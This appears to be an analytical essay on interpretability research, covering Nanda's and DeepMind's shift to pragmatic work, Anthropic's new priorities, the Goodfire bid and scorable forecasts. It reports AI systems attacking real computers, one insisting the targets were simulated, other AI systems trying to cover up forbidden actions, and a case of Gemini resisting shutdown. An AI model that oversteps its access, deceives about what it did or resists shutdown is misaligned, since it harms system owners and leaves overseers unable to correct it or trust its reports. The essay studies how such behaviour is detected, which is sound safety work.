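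Suppressing Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests required very little reverse-engineering, however, because researchers didn't need to know how the model recognises them. The Jacobian lens has a better claim to be called interpretability, since it revealed intermediate steps that researchers then tested by swapping them. It shows which concepts are present and what depends on them, but reveals much less about how the model computed them.

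The objection that the cases are anecdotes is harder to answer. Anthropic has published vivid examples in which internal tools seemed to reveal something, but no count of the problems that the tools missed. They missed at least one serious problem. Anthropic writes that its pre-release auditing gave no warning of misalignment as severe as that in the cybersecurity incidents. Interpretability researchers had found that Mythos 5 knew when its reckless actions were transgressive, which in hindsight looks relevant, but the finding didn't lead anyone to expect that the model would attack real systems while insisting that they were simulated. The behavioural tests didn't either, so the miss doesn't show that interpretability is worse than the alternatives, though it does show that the combined audit is still far from reliably detecting most problems.

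Anthropic is well placed to supply the missing count. After the fourth incident, it scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged in that first stage. Before releasing a model, it could record the problems its internal tools predict, then publish those predictions and compare them with the results of later searches of this size. Skeptics would have to take the result seriously if the tools predicted problems more often than a behavioural audit with the same resources, without many false alarms, but they would seem right to call the evidence anecdotal if the tools mostly explained incidents that somebody had already found.

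## Who has changed course, and what moved them

Outsiders can't easily check how useful interpretability is inside an AI company, but they can see what its researchers choose to work on. Those researchers know about failed projects that nobody published, so a change of direction may reflect evidence that isn't in any paper. But they also switch projects because AI is moving faster than they expected, because their colleagues are excited about something else, or because their employer has a new problem. The public cases may also be unusual. When Dan Hendrycks thanked Neel Nanda for explaining his team's change of direction, he added that "most people pivot quietly".

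### Nanda's smaller hopes

Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, used to think interpretability was a realistic way to get highly reliable safeguards against deceptive AI, and even the only one. The reasoning is that a deceptive model can produce whatever answers its developers want to hear, but the computation behind those answers should be much harder to fake.

In May 2025, after Amodei published *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Nanda wrote that he no longer believed either claim. He thought people who made this argument were applying a double standard, because they saw the deep flaws in behavioural tests but assumed that interpretability had none. In his view, superposition and the errors in existing tools would prevent very confident conclusions even if models never tried to hide anything. Behavioural tests could also become much cleverer. For example, researchers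 could edit a model's chain of thought so that it appears to have decided it isn't being tested, or question many copies that can't coordinate and look for inconsistencies.

Nanda suggested, tentatively, that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9 percent chance of stopping a catastrophe. He didn't expect interpretability or behavioural testing to achieve that for superintelligence without a major breakthrough. Introducing his July interview with Nanda, Wiblin gives a more modest hope, that picking up 90 percent of a model's concepts 90 percent of the time should help people muddle through.

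One of the two 90s is easier to improve than the other. Suppose a tool can detect only 90 percent of a model's concepts, and detects each of those 90 percent of the times the model uses it. If the model uses a detectable concept in three conversations, and the tool's errors are independent, the chance of missing it in all three is one in a thousand. But monitoring more conversations doesn't help with the concepts the tool can't detect. If there is a 10 percent chance that the concept needed to catch a deceptive model is one of these, the tool's success rate can't rise above 90 percent. To reach 99.9 percent overall, other safeguards would have to catch 99 percent of the cases the tool misses.

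This is why Nanda recommends combining several imperfect safeguards, an approach known as the "Swiss cheese" model because each layer has holes. Interpretability can be a valuable layer even if it is no better than a behavioural test, as long as it misses different problems.

Wiblin summarizes Nanda's change of view as a move from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". Nanda gave up the hope that interpretability could make AI safe largely on its own, but he may not value the research any less. With invented numbers, a 5 percent chance of a benefit worth 100 has an expected value of 5, while a 70 percent chance of a benefit worth 10 has an expected value of 7.

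Some of Nanda's doubts come from seeing later work weaken exciting results. He told Wiblin about a well-known paper from David Bau's group, which altered a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When asked how to reach the tower, the model gave directions to Rome, so the edit seemed to have replaced a fact. Later researchers found that if they mentioned the Eiffel Tower before asking where Barack Obama was born, the altered model could also answer "Rome". The edit had probably added a much stronger fact that overrode the old one. Nanda still admires the paper and thinks it showed that models have rich internal structure, but he uses it as an example of how easily researchers can settle on one explanation when several fit.

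He was also humbled by Gemini's resistance to shutdown. He had worried it might be an early case of a model trying to preserve itself, while his manager correctly thought the behaviour was boring.

Nanda's change of mind deserves considerable weight, because he helped found the field and was arguing against his own earlier position. He gives it less weight himself, calling predicting the progress of research "a highly questionable endeavour" and saying he couldn't reason well about what would happen if large numbers of human-level AI systems worked on interpretability.

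### Google DeepMind's two decisions

Google DeepMind's team changed direction twice in 2025, and the first decision is easier to interpret. The team had adopted sparse autoencoders (SAEs) hoping to make any activation readable, which would have made many other problems easier. In the six months after Anthropic's first major SAE paper in 2023, the team showed that SAEs still worked on frontier models, but by its own account it learned little about whether they could achieve that goal.

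The practical tests were more informative. The researchers had predicted that a classifier built from readable features would handle unfamiliar data better, but it mostly didn't. SAEs also did poorly at making models forget selected knowledge. In response, the team made SAE research a lower priority in March 2025.

Nanda and his seven co-authors base the December decision to stop aiming for full reverse-engineering on both the field's record and the new problems and opportunities created by rapid AI progress. They say their strongest argument is that the new approach seems to have more impact. A team can reasonably leave one project for a better one without thinking the first is hopeless, so the decision is weaker evidence against reverse-engineering than an admission of failure would be.

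The team thinks near-complete reverse-engineering is still far out of reach. But it also sees real progress, including useful applications to safety, and notes that these successes came from very incomplete understanding. If a rough picture of a model is already useful, researchers have less reason to spend years completing it. The team doesn't rule out that more ambitious goals could be reached with time and investment, and it isn't asking everyone else to stop pursuing them.

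The team also advises researchers to choose work that suits their strengths. One commenter on the post thought the approach suited a large company's laboratory particularly well, because it has the staff to take on a series of impressive tasks and can easily explain why they matter. A university group could accept everything the team says about the evidence and still choose to study small networks.

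Nanda's essay, his interview and his team's announcement are not three separate changes of mind, since he is the announcement's first author. Josh Engels, another of its authors, had once been more hopeful about SAE probes. Engels's former collaborator Subhash Kantamneni later helped develop natural language autoencoders. Both researchers lost confidence in a particular tool but kept studying what happens inside models.

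### Was it foreseeable?

Responding to the announcement, Hendrycks called the outcome "entirely foreseeable". He said he had doubted mechanistic interpretability for years and had therefore left it out of a 2021 list of unsolved problems in machine-learning safety. He blamed the field's long dominance on poor reasoning and a culture of "genius worship" around Chris Olah, whom he described as a close friend of the community's inner circle.

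Hendrycks was early, and events since have mostly supported him on full reverse-engineering. But leaving a subject off a list is a vague forecast, because we can't tell from it what he expected to fail, by when, or how confident he was. The team also still holds many of the views he would have to predict against, including that work on model internals can make AI safer.

The charge about fashion is harder to test. Nanda agrees that mechanistic interpretability is probably too popular compared with other safety research, and Wiblin says the field grew from a handful of people to hundreds in about five years. Friendship and prestige could have contributed to that growth, and they could also contribute to a rush toward pragmatic work now that prominent researchers have endorsed it.

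Other commenters disagreed about whether the change was good. One welcomed it, citing the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's view that a scientific approach wins acceptance by solving a few problems that its practitioners consider urgent. On that view, interpretability would mature as a science by succeeding at practical tasks.

The commenter who brought up Newton and Darwin saw it as part of a wider loss of ambition in AI safety. Much of the field, he wrote, no longer even tries to do the sort of work that could solve misalignment. Older researchers who had given up at least knew what they were giving up on, and he feared that younger ones would never learn that fundamental progress was possible. (He later clarified that pragmatic interpretability was not his main target and was more principled than much of the work he had in mind.)

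One person replied that he should acknowledge that some researchers really believe they can reduce the risk substantially in small steps. Another thought nearly all progress happens this way, and didn't expect anything to "solve" alignment. A third pointed out that open-ended curiosity had also driven much of the AI progress that now worries people.

This argument is partly about what researchers should want, so no interpretability result could settle it. Someone who thinks only a deep theory of intelligence can prevent disaster will see the change as surrender even if every pragmatic project succeeds.

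### Anthropic's new priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. Its main aim had been to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how they interact. Lindsey writes that the team's priorities have "shifted substantially" over the past year toward work that should help with safety now or within 6 to 18 months.

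Most of Lindsey's reasons concern the company's new need to understand misaligned behaviour, catch it as it happens, and anticipate how training will affect a model's alignment. He also argues that weaker chains of thought make it more urgent to improve and test methods that inspect activations.

The other pressing need is to investigate misbehavior by models. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic then has to work out what a model was "thinking" or what in its context led it to act, and explain the answer publicly. Lindsey's team has put considerable effort into these investigations, including one into an incident during cybersecurity testing by the UK's AI Security Institute.

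The team still does some basic research on model cognition and on generalisation, which is how a model applies what it has learned to new situations. It now works at several levels of abstraction instead of mainly from the smallest parts upwards.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, give a recent example of the team's work on tools. They improved the Jacobian lens, which originally gave equal weight to every text position in its average. Some positions are very noisy and spoil the average. The new version, called the J++ lens, sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, calculates a separate matrix for each cluster, and combines them:

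$$J^{++}_\ell = \sum_c w_c\,J_{\ell,c}$$

Here $J_{\ell,c}$ is the matrix for cluster $c$ at layer $\ell$, and $w_c$ is its learned weight. In practice, the weights mostly discard the clusters that give poor readings. The new lens also calculates each matrix more reliably and filters out spurious words. In the researchers' tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original did. They present this as an early result, like one a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

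A better lens could help an investigator without bringing anyone much closer to a complete list of a model's parts. This kind of research is closer to the top-down approach that Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend than Anthropic's old agenda was, although the lens came from the same team.

The team's move away from full decomposition seems to concede part of the skeptics' case. Anthropic does have new needs, since Claude's break-ins came to light only in the summer of 2026 and the company has to find out why its model attacked somebody's computer. But those needs alone don't explain the move, because a complete account of a model would be an excellent way to find out what the model was thinking. The team's choice suggests that it doesn't expect decomposition to provide such answers within 18 months. That period includes 2027, so Anthropic will probably have to rely on partial tools to meet its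 goal of detecting most model problems by then.

So the skeptics seem to have been right about how soon full understanding would be useful. But they also argued that interpretability should get fewer resources, and Anthropic has concluded nearly the opposite, that it needs interpretability more than before. Anthropic's conclusion is only weak evidence that the tools work. It would want to investigate its incidents however good its tools were, and it judged its findings from Mythos 5's internals inconclusive by themselves. It also has a commercial interest in showing customers and governments that it can explain its models' behaviour.

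The two companies also did not reach their decisions independently. The DeepMind team used Lindsey's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its leading example of pragmatic research, a year before Lindsey's own announcement. Researchers at both companies were reacting to the same results on SAEs and the same rapid progress in AI, so both teams could be making the same mistake.

### Cammarata and the bid for Goodfire

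Nick Cammarata has changed his mind in the other direction and now thinks the outlook for interpretability may be far better than he had feared. He says the car-and-dog circuit he and Olah found in 2019 was the only one of its kind he ever saw. As far as he knows, nobody has published another.

If he is right, the two of them misread an example that helped steer much of the field towards SAEs. But researchers had other reasons to give up on neurons. In 2023, Anthropic researchers scored neurons in a small language model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater couldn't even form a hypothesis about what it did. Cammarata now thinks better tools and newer models account for much of the difference between that result and his own.

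OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, Cammarata's employer. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* (2026), OpenAI's leaders spoke to Goodfire several times during the summer, while staff were struggling to understand how the company's models had caused security breaches inside and outside OpenAI. The Information reported separately that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

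Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire reportedly declined because it thought it could be more valuable in other ways. Goodfire is working with OpenAI anyway. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, lists it as one of four outside groups that will examine the company's models and safeguards from within. Goodfire's researchers will analyse model internals to monitor and debug training runs and improve alignment. The work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz welcomes the extra help with interpretability, but thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

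A possible price of more than 5 billion dollars suggests strong confidence in a field that two leading teams had partly reoriented, but it doesn't mean OpenAI expected full reverse-engineering to succeed. Paying 5 billion dollars can make sense for a 10 percent chance of a benefit worth 50 billion. A buyer would also get Goodfire's staff and software, and could keep them from competitors. OpenAI may have considered this too, since Anthropic already backs Goodfire.

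The timing suggests that OpenAI, like Anthropic, wanted to know why its models had broken into computers. Goodfire's reported refusal may be better evidence of confidence in the technology, because the people who turned down the money know the technology's weaknesses. But people who start an interpretability company are probably unusually optimistic about interpretability.

### Forecasts that someone could score

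These changes would be easier to weigh if the people involved had written down beforehand what they expected and how likely they thought it was. The DeepMind team's failed prediction about SAE classifiers is useful because anyone can compare what the team expected with what happened, even though the team gave no probability. Amodei's bet on interpretability and Hendrycks's early doubts are much harder to score.

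Anthropic has set a clearer target elsewhere. In February 2026, it promised to develop, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks that would do at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. (A bug bounty pays outsiders to find flaws.) The goal covered the classifiers that guard against chemical and biological weapons, and the company said it had moderate confidence of success. It built an automated system, compared it with bounties on its biological weapons classifiers that ran from April to September, and declared the goal complete on 6 October.

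Anthropic was judging its own work, and outsiders might dispute the comparison. But the goal included a rival method, a measure and a date. Amodei's 2027 goal for interpretability has only a date, which is ambiguous. A comparable goal might be that, by the end of 2027, tools that examine a model's internals find more hidden problems than a behavioural audit with the same budget, with no more false alarms.

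People on both sides could then attach probabilities to the target. A common way to score them is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where 1 means that the company met the target and 0 that it didn't:

$$\text{score} = (p - o)^2$$

Lower scores are better. If a skeptic gave the target a 10 percent chance and an optimist gave it 70 percent, they would score 0.01 and 0.49 respectively if the target was missed, and 0.81 and 0.09 if it was met. One forecast wouldn't show who had better judgement, but a dozen on different targets would be more informative than a claim afterwards that the result had been obvious.

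### What would change their minds

Nanda has been the most open about what might make him more hopeful. He said in May 2025 that his pessimism about highly reliable interpretability assumed no major change in how companies train language models or how researchers interpret them. He also made an exception for AI systems that could do the equivalent of thousands of years of interpretability research. These conditions are broad, and he didn't say how he would recognise a sufficient breakthrough. His team uses a more practical test and judges ambitious methods by whether they help with important tasks.

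Cammarata presents his view as a working hypothesis. Judging by his argument, evidence against it would include a second circuit in which a network stores a concept among unrelated neurons and a later layer recovers it, or small networks that packed unrelated things together when they ran short of neurons. He reports that his image models didn't pack things together this way. He hasn't said how many such cases would make him give up the hypothesis.

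Lindsey's reasons suggest that Anthropic's priorities could change if models' written reasoning remained easy to monitor, because the company would have less need to read their activations. That could free researchers for long-term work, but it wouldn't show whether full decomposition is possible.

Hendrycks, Amodei and Gao have not said what result would change their minds.
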